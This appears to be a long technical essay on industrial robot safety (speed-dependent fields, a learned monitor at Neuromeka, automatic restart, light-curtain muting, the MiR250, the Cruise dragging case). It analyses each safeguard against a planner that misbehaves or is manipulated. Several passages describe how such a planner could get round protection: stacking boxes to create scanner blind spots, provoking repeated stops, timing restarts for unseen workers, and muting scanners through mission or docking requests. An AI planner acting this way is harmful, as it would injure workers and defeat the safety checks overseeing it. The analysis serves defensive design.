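The robot stops within its field only if the payload, its centre of mass and the friction of the floor are within specification. Oil or water can make the floor slippery, even though an adversary cannot. If the wheels skid and turn more slowly than the robot slides, the encoders understate its speed, and the robot may select a shorter field when it needs a longer one. The signal that indicates whether the robot is carrying a load also needs protection, because a planner that could falsify it would get the smaller fields.

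The fields also don't cover people's feet. MiR warns that the robot may drive over them and tells employers to have staff wear safety shoes in its operating area. So even when every safety function works, the worst case, whatever the planner does, is that the robot runs over someone's foot.

Speed-dependent fields suit a vehicle better than a fast arm, because a heavy vehicle changes speed slowly. With a full load, the MiR250 accelerates at no more than 0.3 metres per second squared. If it takes 0.1 seconds to register a higher speed and another 0.1 to detect a person and engage the brakes, the vehicle gains at most 0.06 metres per second.

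The pallet arm would gain 1 metre per second before its brakes engage. If it starts at 0.5 metres per second with the small field active, it reaches 1.0 before the field changes, and a worker may cross the edge of the small field at that moment. The arm is moving at 1.5 metres per second by the time the brakes engage. The small field therefore has to be about 1.2 metres deep, twice the depth needed for a steady 0.5 metres per second. With monitored speed, 0.86 metres is enough, because the safety function stops the arm directly instead of selecting a new field and waiting for the scanner to detect somebody in it.

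### A learned monitor on a production line

Laser scanners that react to anything within a fixed distance cause many needless stops in a cramped cell. In 2026 the Korean robot maker Neuromeka tried replacing a fixed-distance rule with a neural network on its own production line in Pohang. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the cell, where two robot arms insert cables into electric motors and solder them. The cell had no fence, and workers approached it every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts and remove finished motors.

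A laser sensor at one corner of the cell measures the surroundings in three dimensions. Software divides the space into cubes 5 centimetres wide and marks the ones that contain the arms or their tools. Ten times a second, the network estimates which cubes contain other objects. If an object fills more than 0.1% of the outer zone, which extends 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table, the arms slow to 70% of their normal speed. If it fills more than 0.1% of the inner zone, they stop. They resume automatically when the person leaves.

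The cell produced 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, and 322 of its 324 insertions succeeded. Interruptions by people raised the average time per motor by about 8%, from 159 seconds to 172.

Kim and colleagues also recorded the production of ten motors and replayed the data under different rules. Their monitor increased production time by an estimated 9%. A conventional rule, which stopped the arms whenever the sensor registered anything within 0.2 metres of the table, increased it by 23%. The replay could not show whether workers would have moved differently around arms that stopped more often, but the difference is large enough to explain why a manufacturer would want the learned monitor.

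Its value as a safeguard is much less certain, because the network never trained on a real person. It learned to recognise people from simulated boxes that moved at random. Its real training data was less than eight minutes of recordings from the cell with nobody present, which the team labelled as empty to stop the network's false alarms.

The 0.1% threshold is also fairly coarse. In the fixed inner zone it is about nine cubes, roughly the space around one hand, so a few fingers might not stop the arms. Somebody walking at 1.6 metres per second crosses the narrowest part of the outer zone in 0.19 seconds, so the network has time for one or two readings to slow the arms before the person reaches the inner zone.

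An ordinary low-level controller enforces the lower speed, and a collision detector stops an arm after it has hit something. The low-level controller would slow both good and bad movements from a learned task controller, which is better than trusting each task controller to slow itself. But a neural network decides when to request the slowdown.

Kim and colleagues present the monitor as a "factory-validated research prototype rather than a certified industrial safety system". The trial's five-hour length supports their caution. Even with no dangerous failures, a trial that long would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.6 per hour, while performance level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

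The 70% speed is supposed to make contact tolerable, so the outer zone relies on power and force limiting instead of a guaranteed stop. A supplementary note compares the arms' kinetic energy with limits for different parts of the body. At the reduced speed, the more energetic arm reached 0.295 joules. That is within the limits for a blunt blow to a hand (0.49 joules), a forearm (1.3) or the chest (1.6), but 2.7 times the limit for the face (0.11).

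Kim and colleagues consider a blow to the head unlikely because the tools work between 0.9 and 1.2 metres above the floor. A worker who bends over the table to look at a motor would put their face at about that height. Energy falls with the square of speed, so slowing to 43% instead of 70% would satisfy the face limit. This would require changing only one setting.

If the same arm did not obey the command to slow down, it would carry about 0.60 joules at normal speed, which is over the limit for a hand. The energy could be even higher, because the analysis used movements that the arms made during the job, and a misbehaving planner could choose faster ones.

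The calculation also assumes blunt contact with someone who is free to move away. A worker's hand could be caught between a tool and the table, in which case a much lower limit applies. One of the arms also holds a soldering iron, which can burn someone at any speed.

### Whether slow contact is safe

In the pallet cell, slowing shortens the arm's stopping distance, and the arm should still never touch anyone, whereas in the soldering cell slowing is meant to make contact harmless. The usual figure for a harmless speed is 0.25 metres per second, the ceiling for the reduced-speed function in ISO 10218.

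In *Reduced-speed in collaborative mode*, a discussion on the Universal Robots user forum, one user asks whether the 2025 edition now forbids the arm from moving faster than this figure wherever people can touch it. Another replies that the standard only defines "reduced speed", so designers who rely on that function must stay below the limit, while others can justify a higher speed through a risk assessment.

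An integrator in the same discussion describes a palletising robot with a padded suction gripper that runs at 0.65 metres per second. A safety engineer made it collide with a force gauge in the positions that looked most dangerous, and the readings were within the standard's limits. This is reasonable evidence that the robot's programmed movements stay within those limits, but a misbehaving planner could use other positions. A force limit that holds for every command would require measurements in the worst position the arm can reach and a safety function that stops the arm from exceeding the test speed.

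A robot can injure someone even at speeds below 0.25 metres per second. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* argues that heavy robots exceed the contact limits in the reduced-speed mode, and that the mode is suitable only for blunt shapes. The claim about heavy robots is easy to check against the paper's energy limits, because at 0.25 metres per second each joule of kinetic energy (½mv²) corresponds to 32 kilograms of moving mass.

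| Contact | Energy limit | Moving mass that reaches it at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Chest, blunt | 1.6 J | 51 kg |
| Hand, blunt | 0.49 J | 16 kg |
| Face, blunt | 0.11 J | 3.5 kg |
| Trapped body part, wedge-shaped tool | 0.05 J | 1.6 kg |
| Trapped body part, sharp edge | 0.02 J | 0.6 kg |

Even without the arm, the 20-kilogram box in the pallet robot's gripper exceeds the energy limit for a hand. A simple method in the standard counts half of the robot's total mass as the moving mass in a collision. If the pallet arm weighs 500 kilograms, the impact energy is 7.8 joules, almost five times the limit for the chest. To stay within that limit, the arm would have to slow to about 0.11 metres per second.

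Half the total mass is a crude estimate of the mass a person feels in a collision, which depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the blow. The framework paper calculates this effective mass from the pose and direction instead. For the small arm in its experiments, the result was 4.3 kilograms in the pose tested. At 0.25 metres per second the arm would carry 0.13 joules, which is harmless to a hand if the tool is blunt but more than six times the limit if the tool has a sharp edge and the hand is trapped.

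The limits for sharp tools are less certain than those for blunt ones. They come from experiments on skin damage in dew claws, and the paper assumes that human skin behaves the same way. Still, a factor of six leaves a lot of room for error.

Trapping makes so much difference because a person who is free to move gets pushed away. The paper cites experiments in which serious skin injuries required impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher when the body part was free than when it was trapped. A planner trying to cause harm would aim for the trapped case, and the pallet cell has many places where it could trap someone, between the box and the stack or between the gripper and the frame.

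A speed limit also does not restrict how hard the motors push after contact. Once the arm has pinned a hand against the stack, it is barely moving, so a monitor that checks only speed will detect no fault while the arm keeps pressing.

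## Automatic restart and the assumption that stops are rare

Automatic restart saves time in the pallet cell because no one has to check the area and press the reset button after a protective stop. The arm resumes based on sensor readings alone, and nothing limits how often it can stop and resume.

### Reset and restart

ISO 13849-1 distinguishes a *reset*, which ends the stop condition and makes the safeguard ready to act again, from a *restart*, which sets the arm in motion. *5.2.2 Manual reset function*, a forum post that quotes the standard's rules, says a manual reset must be a deliberate action that starts no movement by itself and only prepares the control system to accept a separate start command. The reset button has to be outside the danger zone, with a good view of it.

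A taped-down button would defeat this check. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), the 2023 edition of the standard therefore requires a change in the button's signal, so keeping the button pressed does not trigger a reset.

A *restart interlock* prevents a machine from restarting by itself after a sensor has tripped. According to SICK's glossary entry *Restart interlock*, the interlock can sit in the sensor or in the safety controller. Automatic restart means running without this interlock, so the planner's next command moves the arm as soon as the field is clear.

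A cell with a manual reset may also let the planner give the start command, which is harmless if the planner cannot operate the reset. But an integrator might also wire the reset input to the ordinary controller so that a technician can clear stops from an office. If the planner can write to that controller's outputs, an adversary could then reset the cell at any moment, and the reset button would no longer protect anyone. DGUV notes that the 2023 edition restricts remote access by default to protect people whose presence goes unnoticed.

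The arm also has to stay still while it waits. Some arms keep their drive power after a protective stop, and the motors hold the joints in place. IFA (2017), a guide to ISO 13849-1 from the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, calls this state a *safe operating stop*. While the motors are powered, a safety function has to detect any movement and cut the power.

If a bad command reached the drives in this state, the pallet arm could accelerate to 0.5 metres per second during the 0.1-second reaction time and travel about 5 centimetres before stopping. That is no danger to someone at the edge of the field, but it could hurt a worker with a hand on the stopped arm.

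### What a clear field proves

Automatic restart assumes that a clear field means nobody is within the robot's reach. If that is true, automatic restart does not raise the worst case. Suppose a worker leaves the 1.6-metre field, the arm restarts and the worker immediately turns back. The worker is then 1.6 metres from an arm moving at no more than 2.0 metres per second, which is the situation the field was sized for. Even if the planner repeats this a hundred times, the arm will still halt short of the worker, as long as the hardware works.

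Whether the assumption is true depends on what the sensor covers. IEC 62046 (2026), the international standard for applying sensors that detect people around machines, distinguishes a *trip function* from a *presence sensing function*. The light curtain at the pallet exit has only a trip function. Once a worker has walked through it, the beams are unbroken again, although the worker is now standing beside the arm. Automatic restart is therefore indefensible if there is room to stand behind a light curtain and nothing else detects people there.

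The floor-level scanner is better because it keeps detecting a person who stays in the field. But it misses a worker who steps onto the pallet to straighten a box, because both feet are then above the scanning plane, and it can't detect someone crouching behind a loaded pallet.

The planner can create some of these blind spots, because it decides where the boxes go. An adversarial planner could stack a wall of boxes between the scanner and one corner of the cell, then wait for somebody to go there. The designer has to check the scanner's view with the boxes in the worst arrangement the arm can build, or add a second scanner on the opposite side.

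A restart near an undetected person is severe because the arm needs very little room to gain speed. Suppose someone stands 0.3 metres from the tool and the arm accelerates at 5 metres per second squared:

v = √(2 × 5 × 0.3) ≈ 1.7 metres per second

The arm covers the distance in 0.35 seconds. If half of its 500-kilogram mass is counted as moving, it hits with about 375 joules, more than 200 times the limit for a blunt blow to the chest. The protective stop cannot prevent this because the scanner has not detected anyone.

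A *slow restart* uses monitored speed to hold the arm to 0.25 metres per second at first, which gives the person 1.2 seconds to notice and step back. An adversary could approach at that speed and then accelerate over the last 5 centimetres before contact, reaching 0.75 metres per second before the monitor engaged the brakes. A monitor that reacted in 0.02 seconds would reduce this to 0.35 metres per second. Even 0.25 metres per second is too fast for harmless contact with an arm this heavy, so the main benefit of a slow restart is the extra time the person has to move away.

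Standards bodies give a good deal of attention to the person inside the cell. According to its table of contents, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 has separate clauses on restart interlocks and resets, protection from unexpected restart, and preventing people from being trapped in the safeguarded space. IEC 62046 lists the restart interlock as an optional function of detection equipment. Its July 2026 edition covers *whole body access*, where a person can get completely inside, in more detail than the 2018 edition.

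ISO 12895, a separate standard on whole body access, was a final draft awaiting approval in mid-2026, according to ISO. IBF Solutions' *The new standard prEN ISO 12895* describes the 2025 draft, which counts a round or square opening more than 240 millimetres across as large enough for a whole person. If a person can get in, the draft calls for measures against the resulting risk, with a manual reset for restart.

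The pallet cell's open side is far wider than 240 millimetres. The measures in ISO's draft include eliminating places where people can remain undetected, detecting anyone inside and blocking the reset while they are there. They also include a warning before the machine starts and a timed sequence of manual resets. For instance, a worker might have to press a button inside the cell, then walk out past the blind spots and press another before the time runs out.

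Justifying automatic restart would first require eliminating the places where a person can stand undetected. A warning is weaker protection, because it helps only people who hear it, understand it and can get away.

### Two kinds of restart on one robot

The MiR250, the factory vehicle with speed-dependent fields, restarts automatically after some stops but needs a person to restart it after others. If it stopped because its scanners detected somebody, it resumes once the protective field has been clear for two seconds, according to MiR. After an overspeed stop, or a speed violation while the protective fields are muted, someone must press the Restart button. After an emergency stop, someone must release the emergency stop buttons and then press Restart.

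This division is sensible because the scanners can confirm that a person has left the field, but not that the cause of the robot's excess speed is gone. The cause could be a drive fault, a steep ramp or bad software, so someone should investigate.

A misbehaving planner can avoid the button by staying below the speed limit and driving at people. The robot stops, and two seconds after the worker steps aside, it can approach the worker again. Each approach should end before the robot reaches the worker's legs, so the worst case for a single approach does not change. But the reset conditions don't limit the number of approaches.

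MiR's protective fields miss feet, so they may not detect a worker standing beside the robot's path with one foot in front of a wheel. The robot would then restart after the two-second wait with the foot in its way.

The button is also less reliable than the stops it releases. MiR rates the manual restart function at performance level b, below the overspeed function (c) and the emergency stop (d). Its probability of dangerous failure is 4.29 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one failure in 27 years of continuous running. A fault that released the robot without a button press would matter only while such a stop was in force, so the weaker rating adds little risk if these stops are rare.

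### What the person at the button adds

A manual reset lets someone check for people, and it also limits how often a cell can stop. Each reset takes 45 seconds in the pallet cell, so the cell can stop at most 80 times an hour, even with someone always at the button. That person would notice something was wrong long before the rate got that high. With automatic restart, each stop takes 8 seconds, so the cell can stop up to 450 times an hour with nobody there.

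A bolted-down arm cannot follow people around as a vehicle can, but its planner can provoke stops in other ways. It can drop boxes so that workers keep coming in to pick them up, or exceed the limits on the arm's movement.

In the version of the cell with graded slowing, a safety function stops the arm if the arm does not slow down for a worker in the outer zone. If that stop clears automatically after two seconds, the planner can break the speed limit more than 1,000 times an hour while the worker stays there.

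This matters even if each restart is very likely to be safe. Suppose one restart in 100,000 happens with somebody in a blind spot. The pallet cell stops about five times an hour and runs 3,520 hours a year (16 hours a day for 220 days), so it restarts about 17,600 times a year. A dangerous restart would then occur about once in six years. If the cell restarted every 10 seconds and the proportion stayed the same, a dangerous restart would occur about 13 times a year.

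An adversarial planner could do worse, because planners often have their own cameras. If the cameras show a worker whom the safety scanner cannot detect, the planner can hold the arm still until that worker is within reach. The one-in-100,000 figure comes from the ordinary timing of restarts, so it is not an upper bound for a planner that chooses the timing.

The manual reset has weaknesses too. A person who presses the button 40 times a shift may stop checking the cell first, and a tall stack can hide a colleague from the person at the button as well as from the scanner. But the planner cannot press the button, and a run of unexplained stops gives whoever presses it a reason to investigate.

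### Where reliability figures assume that stops are rare

The demand rate, or how often a safety function has to act, affects the figures for probability of dangerous failure per hour, although the two look independent. The conditions for a restart also affect these figures. DGUV points out that the 2023 edition requires the specification of each safety function to include both.

Before building a safety function, a designer works out its required reliability level from the severity of the possible injury, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the harm. IFA counts exposure as frequent if people intervene more than once every 15 minutes. People enter the pallet cell's field every 12 minutes on average, so their exposure is frequent. With frequent exposure and a possible fatal injury, the function must meet level d if a person could avoid the arm and level e if that is scarcely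 possible. If exposure were rare and brief, each required level would be one lower.

The designer may lower the required level by one more step if a hazardous event is unlikely. The grounds for this include the reliability of the ordinary control system and the accident history of comparable machines. IFA asks, for example, how likely a standard controller is to start a drive by mistake.

Neither ground holds if the planner misbehaves, because it can start the drive on purpose, and accidents in cells that run fixed scripts are poor evidence about a learned model. A worst case that doesn't depend on the planner therefore can't include this reduction.

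Some safety functions use a category 2 structure, in which a single channel performs the function and other equipment tests it. A fault does no harm if a test finds it before the next demand. According to DGUV, this requires at least 100 tests for every demand. The test can instead run at the moment of the demand, if it is fast enough to prevent the hazard.

The reason for the ratio is easy to derive. Suppose demands arrive at random at an average rate r, and tests take place at a fixed interval T. A fault is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests, so the chance that a demand comes before the next test is:

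p = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

With 100 tests per demand, this is about 0.5%. It rises to 2% with 25 tests per demand, 37% with one, and 90% when ten demands arrive between tests.

*The SISTEMA Cookbook 4* (Hauke, Apfeld and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a channel with a mean time to dangerous failure of 100 years and tests that detect 90% of its dangerous faults. With 100 tests per demand, the function's probability of dangerous failure is 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The standard also permits as few as 25 tests per demand if the designer adds 10% to that probability, which gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

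For the same channel, the formula gives roughly 6 × 10⁻⁷ with one test per demand. As demands become even more frequent, testing has almost no effect, and the figure approaches the channel's untested rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, just outside level d. Hauke and colleagues likewise conclude that periodic tests can never be frequent enough for a function that has to act continually, so only a test at the moment of demand is sufficient.

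A category 2 function in the pallet cell would need a test every 7 seconds at five stops an hour. If the planner provoked a stop every 10 seconds, the function would need ten tests a second. Electronic tests can run that fast, but a test that has to move a mechanical part usually cannot. The MiR250's personnel detection is a category 2 function, so its rating also relies on one of the two conditions, and a designer who wants a figure that holds for any planner needs to know which.

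**Wear.** Contactors, the heavy-duty switches that connect power to the drives, wear out with use. Manufacturers therefore state their life in operations. The *B10D* value is the number of operations by which 10% of the components have failed dangerously. For contactors at their nominal load, IFA gives 1.3 million. The formula in ISO 13849-1 converts this into a mean time to dangerous failure:

MTTFD = B10D / (0.1 × n_op)

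where n_op is the number of operations a year. The factor 0.1 comes from treating the failure rate λ as constant. If 10% of the components have failed by time T10D, then 1 − e^(−λ·T10D) = 0.1, so λ is about 0.1 divided by T10D. The time T10D is simply B10D divided by n_op, and the component needs replacing when it is reached.

| Stops, over 3,520 hours a year | Operations a year | MTTFD | Replace after |
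|---|---|---|---|
| One an hour | 3,520 | about 3,700 years | 370 years |
| Five an hour (the pallet cell) | 17,600 | 740 years | 74 years |
| 80 an hour (manual reset without a pause) | 281,600 | 46 years | 4.6 years |
| One every 10 seconds | 1,267,200 | about 10 years | 1 year |

Most of this range doesn't affect the official figures. Except in category 4, the most fault-tolerant structure, the standard caps each channel's mean time to dangerous failure at 100 years, so contactor wear alone starts to matter only above about 37 stops an hour. An ordinary cell never gets near that rate, but a planner that provokes stops can exceed it within minutes. The reliability calculation in the cell's safety file would then no longer be accurate.

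The last row is worse than it looks, because a contactor's failure rate rises as it wears. IFA illustrates this with a curve on which the rate rises with the square of time. On that curve, 10% of contactors have failed dangerously after one year and 57% after two, whereas a constant rate would give 19% after two years. Two contactors in series protect against a single failure, but both switch at every stop, so they wear out together. The safety controller then has to detect the first failure and keep the arm still until someone replaces the contactor.

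Only stops that operate a part subject to wear count toward n_op. An arm that keeps its drive power after a protective stop does not switch its contactors, so provoked stops do not wear them faster. MiR lists brake engagement as part of the reaction to overspeed but not to personnel detection, which suggests that ordinary encounters with people do not engage the brakes. Keeping the power on reduces hardware wear but allows the 5-centimetre movement described above.

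Stops can also be too rare. IFA warns that a pneumatic valve's seals may swell if the valve stays in one position too long, and that dirt can make a hydraulic valve stick. It suggests switching such valves regularly, for example at intervals of less than eight hours. A few unnecessary stops a day may therefore help keep these valves working, and in a two-channel system each stop can also reveal a fault.

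IFA tells designers to estimate the number of operations for the expected application, using the worst case where appropriate. For a misbehaving planner, the worst case is the largest number of stops that the restart logic allows. Without a limit on restarts, the designer has to base the estimate on the shortest cycle the machine can perform.

### A car that moved again after stopping

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 3.4 metres per second, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

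Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering company Exponent analysed the vehicle's data. According to their reports, which Cruise published in January 2024, the software misread the collision as an impact on the side of the car. The software responded to side impacts by pulling the car out of traffic. A side camera captured the woman's feet and lower legs, but the software did not track her.

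The car moved the second time because its software misidentified why it had stopped and restarted it. A rule that kept the car stationary after any collision until a person had checked the situation would have prevented the dragging, regardless of what the software concluded about the impact. But a stationary car blocks traffic and may be in a dangerous place, which the pull-over response was meant to avoid.

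In a recall filing with the US road safety regulator in November 2023, Cruise said it had changed the software on 950 vehicles so that they would stay still in a similar case. It estimated that, without the change, a comparable collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That estimate describes accidents in ordinary traffic, and would not hold for a planner that caused collisions or one that someone had tricked into misreading them.

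The taxi accident is a clear example of a blind spot at restart, since the person in danger was too close for the software to recognise. However, it is a single case, and the taxi was not an industrial robot with a protective field.

### Putting a limit on restarts

A designer can keep most of the benefit of automatic restart by limiting how often it happens. The simplest way is a counter in the safety controller that allows a set number of automatic restarts an hour and then requires someone to press the button. The planner must not be able to clear the counter or change its clock.

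The limit has to be high enough for ordinary traffic. If people enter the pallet cell's field at random, five times an hour on average, about 1.4% of hours will have more than 10 entries. With 16 running hours a day, a limit of 10 would lock the cell roughly once every four or five days, and a limit of 15 about once in four years. Real traffic bunches at breaks and shift changes, so a designer should check the limit against a few weeks of recorded stops.

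A limit of 15 automatic restarts an hour also limits contactor wear, whatever the planner does. If each restart allows one further stop, the contactors switch no more than about 53,000 times a year, apart from the few stops that follow a button press. At that rate they last more than 24 years, longer than the 20-year service life that ISO 13849-1 normally assumes.

An hourly limit still allows a burst of 15 stops in two minutes, so the counter needs a second rule, such as a lockout after three stops in one minute. Some causes should lock the arm at the first stop, including contact with an unknown object, a speed violation and a disagreement between two safety channels, because a clear field is not evidence that the problem is gone. The arm can still restart automatically after stops caused by a person walking past.

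A slow restart adds very little further delay. Holding the pallet arm to 0.25 metres per second for three seconds after each stop loses at most about 2.6 seconds of normal movement, or less than two minutes over a 40-stop shift. The slow period gives anyone the sensors have missed some time to get clear, but someone who is trapped or has not noticed the arm will still be there when it returns to full speed.

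Neither measure lowers the worst case for a single restart, since the robot can still hit a person in a blind spot. Bringing that risk back to zero requires sensors that cover every place a person can stand, or a manual reset by someone who can see those places.

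## Muting and who decides when a safeguard is suspended

Automatic restart happens after a safeguard has stopped the arm, whereas muting prevents the stop. In the pallet cell, muting lets a loaded pallet pass through the light curtain at the conveyor opening while the arm keeps working.

According to SICK's *Functional safety*, an article on pallet-handling machines, the ISO 13849 definition allows only the safety-related parts of the control system to mute a safety function. The planner is not one of those parts, so it cannot mute a safety function under this definition. Manufacturers use the word more loosely, and some robots mute their sensors on command from ordinary software.

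Muting is easy to confuse with three other ways of relaxing a safeguard.

| Term | What happens to the safeguard | Example in the pallet cell |
|---|---|---|
| Muting | The control system suspends it briefly and automatically | The curtain ignores a passing pallet |
| Blanking | Chosen beams stop counting while the others keep working | A conveyor rail permanently blocks the lowest beam |
| Bypass | A person overrides it by hand | A technician drives out a jammed pallet |
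| Field switching | One protective field replaces another | A slow arm gets a shallower field |

Muting can leave the whole opening unprotected without anyone's involvement, whereas blanking and field switching leave some detection in place and a bypass requires a person to act.

### How a pallet gets through a light curtain

Suppose a conveyor brings half-loaded pallets into the cell at 0.2 metres per second for the arm to finish loading, and each load is 1.2 metres long. A light curtain detects only that something has broken its beams, so other sensors have to recognise the pallet.

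Siemens' *Sequential Muting of a Light Curtain with S7-1500* (2021), a worked example from the German automation company, describes two common layouts. One has four sensors, with a pair on each side of the curtain. The other has two light beams that cross diagonally just inside the curtain, which takes fewer parts but works only for loads above a minimum length and width. With crossed beams, a pallet enters like this:

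1. The load breaks one of the crossed beams, which starts a timer.
2. The load breaks the other beam within a set time. Muting begins and an indicator lamp comes on.
3. The load moves through the curtain while it blocks both beams. This takes about 6 seconds in the pallet cell.
4. One of the beams clears. Muting ends and the curtain guards the opening again.

The rules for this sequence come from IEC 61496-1, a standard for equipment that detects people. ABB's *AC500-S safety user manual* restates them for programmers of ABB's safety controllers. Muting needs at least two independent, hard-wired signals, so one stuck sensor cannot start it. The sensors can be ordinary ones because the controller checks them against each other.

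The signals must also arrive in the right order or with the right timing. ABB's program allows at most 4 seconds between the two beam signals. At the pallet cell's conveyor speed, the load moves 0.8 metres in that time, so a designer could set the limit to 1 second and still allow for a slightly askew pallet.

Muting cannot begin once the curtain has tripped, so an arriving pallet cannot cancel a stop already in force. Muting ends when the first of the two signals changes, even if the curtain is still blocked. If it lasted until the curtain cleared, a person walking close behind the load could prolong it.

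A time limit on muting restores the safeguard if the conveyor jams. ABB's program accepts any limit up to 120 minutes, which is far too long for a load that needs 6 seconds, because a jam could leave the opening unguarded for two hours. With a limit of 8 seconds, a jam stops the arm almost at once, and the arm stays still until an operator clears the fault and presses reset.

### What has to be true while the curtain is muted

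Muting is safe only if nobody can get in while it lasts, or if nothing inside can hurt someone who does. The sequence of sensors and timers restricts muting to the moments when the designer expects one of these conditions to hold, but it does not ensure that either does.

At a conveyor opening, the load is supposed to keep people out by filling the gap. Siemens warns that the designer must ensure a person cannot produce the same sequence of signals as a load. In *Muting in practice*, von Pfeil (2026) adds that the standard allows at most 200 millimetres of free space beside the goods, but that real gaps are often much wider. As safety director at the sensor maker Leuze, von Pfeil has a commercial interest, but the claim is plausible because factories change their products more often than they change their fences.

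In the pallet cell, the planner builds the loads. If the opening is 1.2 metres wide and a full load is 0.8 metres wide, the gap on each side is 200 millimetres. A misbehaving planner could send out a pallet with a single column of boxes 0.4 metres wide, which would widen each gap to 400 millimetres, enough for an adult to walk through sideways. The designer therefore has to check the narrowest load that can start muting, whatever the planner normally stacks.

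One design von Pfeil describes avoids this problem. Two laser scanners form a vertical field across the opening, and sensors measure the position and width of the goods. The safety system then opens only the part of the field that the load will fill, so someone walking beside a narrow load still stops the machine. This design is closer to blanking than to muting and can reach performance level d.

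The other way to make muting safe is to remove the hazard. If the arm is still or cannot reach the opening from its current position, a person who walks in is not in danger from it at that moment.

Keeping the muting brief does not replace either condition. If 32 pallets pass in an eight-hour shift, the opening is unguarded for 192 seconds, less than 1% of the time. With a well-behaved planner, a person would rarely be at the opening during those seconds. But a misbehaving planner that controls the conveyor could wait until someone is standing there before it moves the pallet.

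### Where the muting signal comes from

Whether muting preserves the planner-independent worst case depends mostly on what can start the muting. As before, the test is whether muting raises B, the worst possible harm, when an adversary replaces the planner.

The adversary cannot write to muting sensors that are wired to the safety controller, but it can choose when a real pallet arrives and how the boxes are arranged on it. B therefore stays at zero only if every load that starts muting also blocks the opening. An engineer can check this by measuring the opening, the sensor positions and the boxes.

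ABB recommends adding an enabling signal that the ordinary process controller turns on only when the machine cycle calls for a pallet. Muting requires this signal, but the signal alone cannot cause it. If the adversary controls the signal and leaves it on all day, the cell is as safe as one without it. If the adversary withholds the signal, the next pallet causes a fault and the arm stops until somebody resets it. The planner can safely control this signal because the worst it can do with it is waste time.

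Some systems use a signal from the process controller and one from the light curtain instead of separate muting sensors. In the version von Pfeil describes, the controller signals the curtain when the load is less than 200 millimetres away. If something breaks the curtain within the next four seconds, the curtain treats it as the expected load.

The 200-millimetre rule leaves no room for a person to slip in ahead of the pallet, but only if the process controller follows it. The curtain's own four-second window is much looser, since a person can walk 6.4 metres in that time. If the planner can set the control signal, the only other evidence of a pallet is that something broke the beams, which a person can also do. The design therefore keeps B at zero only if the planner cannot write to the process controller or to anything that decides when the controller sends the signal. This is harder to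 guarantee when a factory runs the planner and the process controller on one computer.

With a safety-rated robot position, the safety controller allows muting only while it measures that the arm is still or inside a zone away from the opening. ABB's *Functional safety and SafeMove for OmniCore* describes supervision of standstill, axis speed and tool speed, so controllers that can do this are already on sale. The adversary can start muting by parking the arm, but the arm cannot hit anyone while it is parked.

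The zone needs a margin because the pallet arm could cross its boundary at full speed. With a 0.1-second reaction time and braking, the arm would travel another 0.6 metres before stopping. Someone may also have walked in through the curtain during muting, so when muting ends, the controller has to keep the arm in its zone until a scanner inside the cell, or a person at the reset button, has confirmed that the cell is empty.

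One option is to switch the safeguard off when the planner reports that a pallet is arriving or that the robot is docking. An adversary could send the same report while a worker is standing in the opening. B then rises from zero to a collision with the arm at 2.0 metres per second. Adding checks to the planner's software does not help, because the adversary replaces those too.

If the planner can request that a safeguard be suspended, it becomes part of the safety function and would have to meet the same reliability requirement as the scanner and the brakes. For performance level d, that means no more than one dangerous false request in a million hours. This is very difficult to show for a learned model, and the figure would not cover a planner that someone had manipulated.

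| Source of the signal | What the adversary can do | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired sensors | Choose when a pallet arrives and how it is loaded | None, if every such load blocks the opening |
| Process controller plus curtain | Nothing, unless it can write to the process controller | None, if the two are separate |
| Safety-rated position | Park the arm | None, if the controller accounts for people who came in |
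| Planner's request | Mute at the worst moment | Rises to the harm the robot can do without the safeguard |

### Stopping for the pallet instead

The pallet cell could also run without muting. The curtain would stay active, so each pallet would break it and stop the arm. A *sequential restart* would then start the arm again only after the load had left the opening, the curtain was clear, and the scanners inside the cell detected nobody, in that order. The conveyor would have to keep running during the stop, so it would need its own safeguards against trapping people.

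A sequential restart requires the safety system to confirm that the cell is empty while the arm is still, whereas muting requires it to distinguish a pallet from a person while the arm is moving. Confirming that the cell is empty is usually easier, though it needs the same full sensor coverage as any automatic restart. An adversary could still waste time by sending pallets back and forth, but the arm would not move while the opening was occupied.

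Without muting, the arm loses a modest amount of working time. If it loses 8 seconds for each of 32 pallets, that adds up to a little over four minutes a shift, or 0.9%. If somebody has to press a reset button each time and each stop takes 45 seconds, the loss is 24 minutes, or 5%. In a cell with only one pallet position, most of those 8 seconds would be lost even with muting, because the arm has nothing to stack on while the pallets change over. Muting therefore saves time mainly in cells where the arm can carry on at a second pallet.

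### A vehicle that mutes its own scanners

Muting is harder to avoid on a mobile robot that has to drive right up to a shelf or charging station. Without muting, the MiR250's scanners would register the shelf as an obstacle and stop the robot short of it. Muting also reduces the space a robot needs. According to MiR, the robot needs 1.8 metres to turn on the spot in its standard configuration and 1.2 metres with an improved setup and muted fields. Two robots normally need a corridor 3.0 metres wide to pass each other, but 1.7 metres is enough with muted fields and a smaller safety outline.

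MiR is short for Mobile Industrial Robots, and the company's manuals are specific about what can start muting. Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR250 Shelf Carrier User Guide* (2023), for a MiR250 with a shelf-lifting module, gives three routes:

- The robot mutes its fields automatically when it docks at most types of marker, the targets it uses to line itself up.
- A mission, which is a stored list of actions for the robot, can include an action called "Mute protective fields".
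- A person driving the robot by joystick can select muting and confirm it in a dialog box.

Software cannot take the joystick route alone, because someone has to turn a key on the robot to manual mode, but it can take the other two. Mobile Industrial Robots' *Robot interface Reference Guide* (2021) lists muting alongside ordinary mission actions such as moving and waiting, and notes that other programs can control the robot through web requests. An administrator has to enable the muting action first, but docking mutes the fields even if that action is left off.

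A planner that can write missions can mute the scanners, and one that only picks from a list can mute them if the list includes docking at the usual markers. The procedure for adding the action to a mission does not require a separate sensor to confirm that the robot has reached a dock. Muting is therefore a request from the planner under the replacement test.

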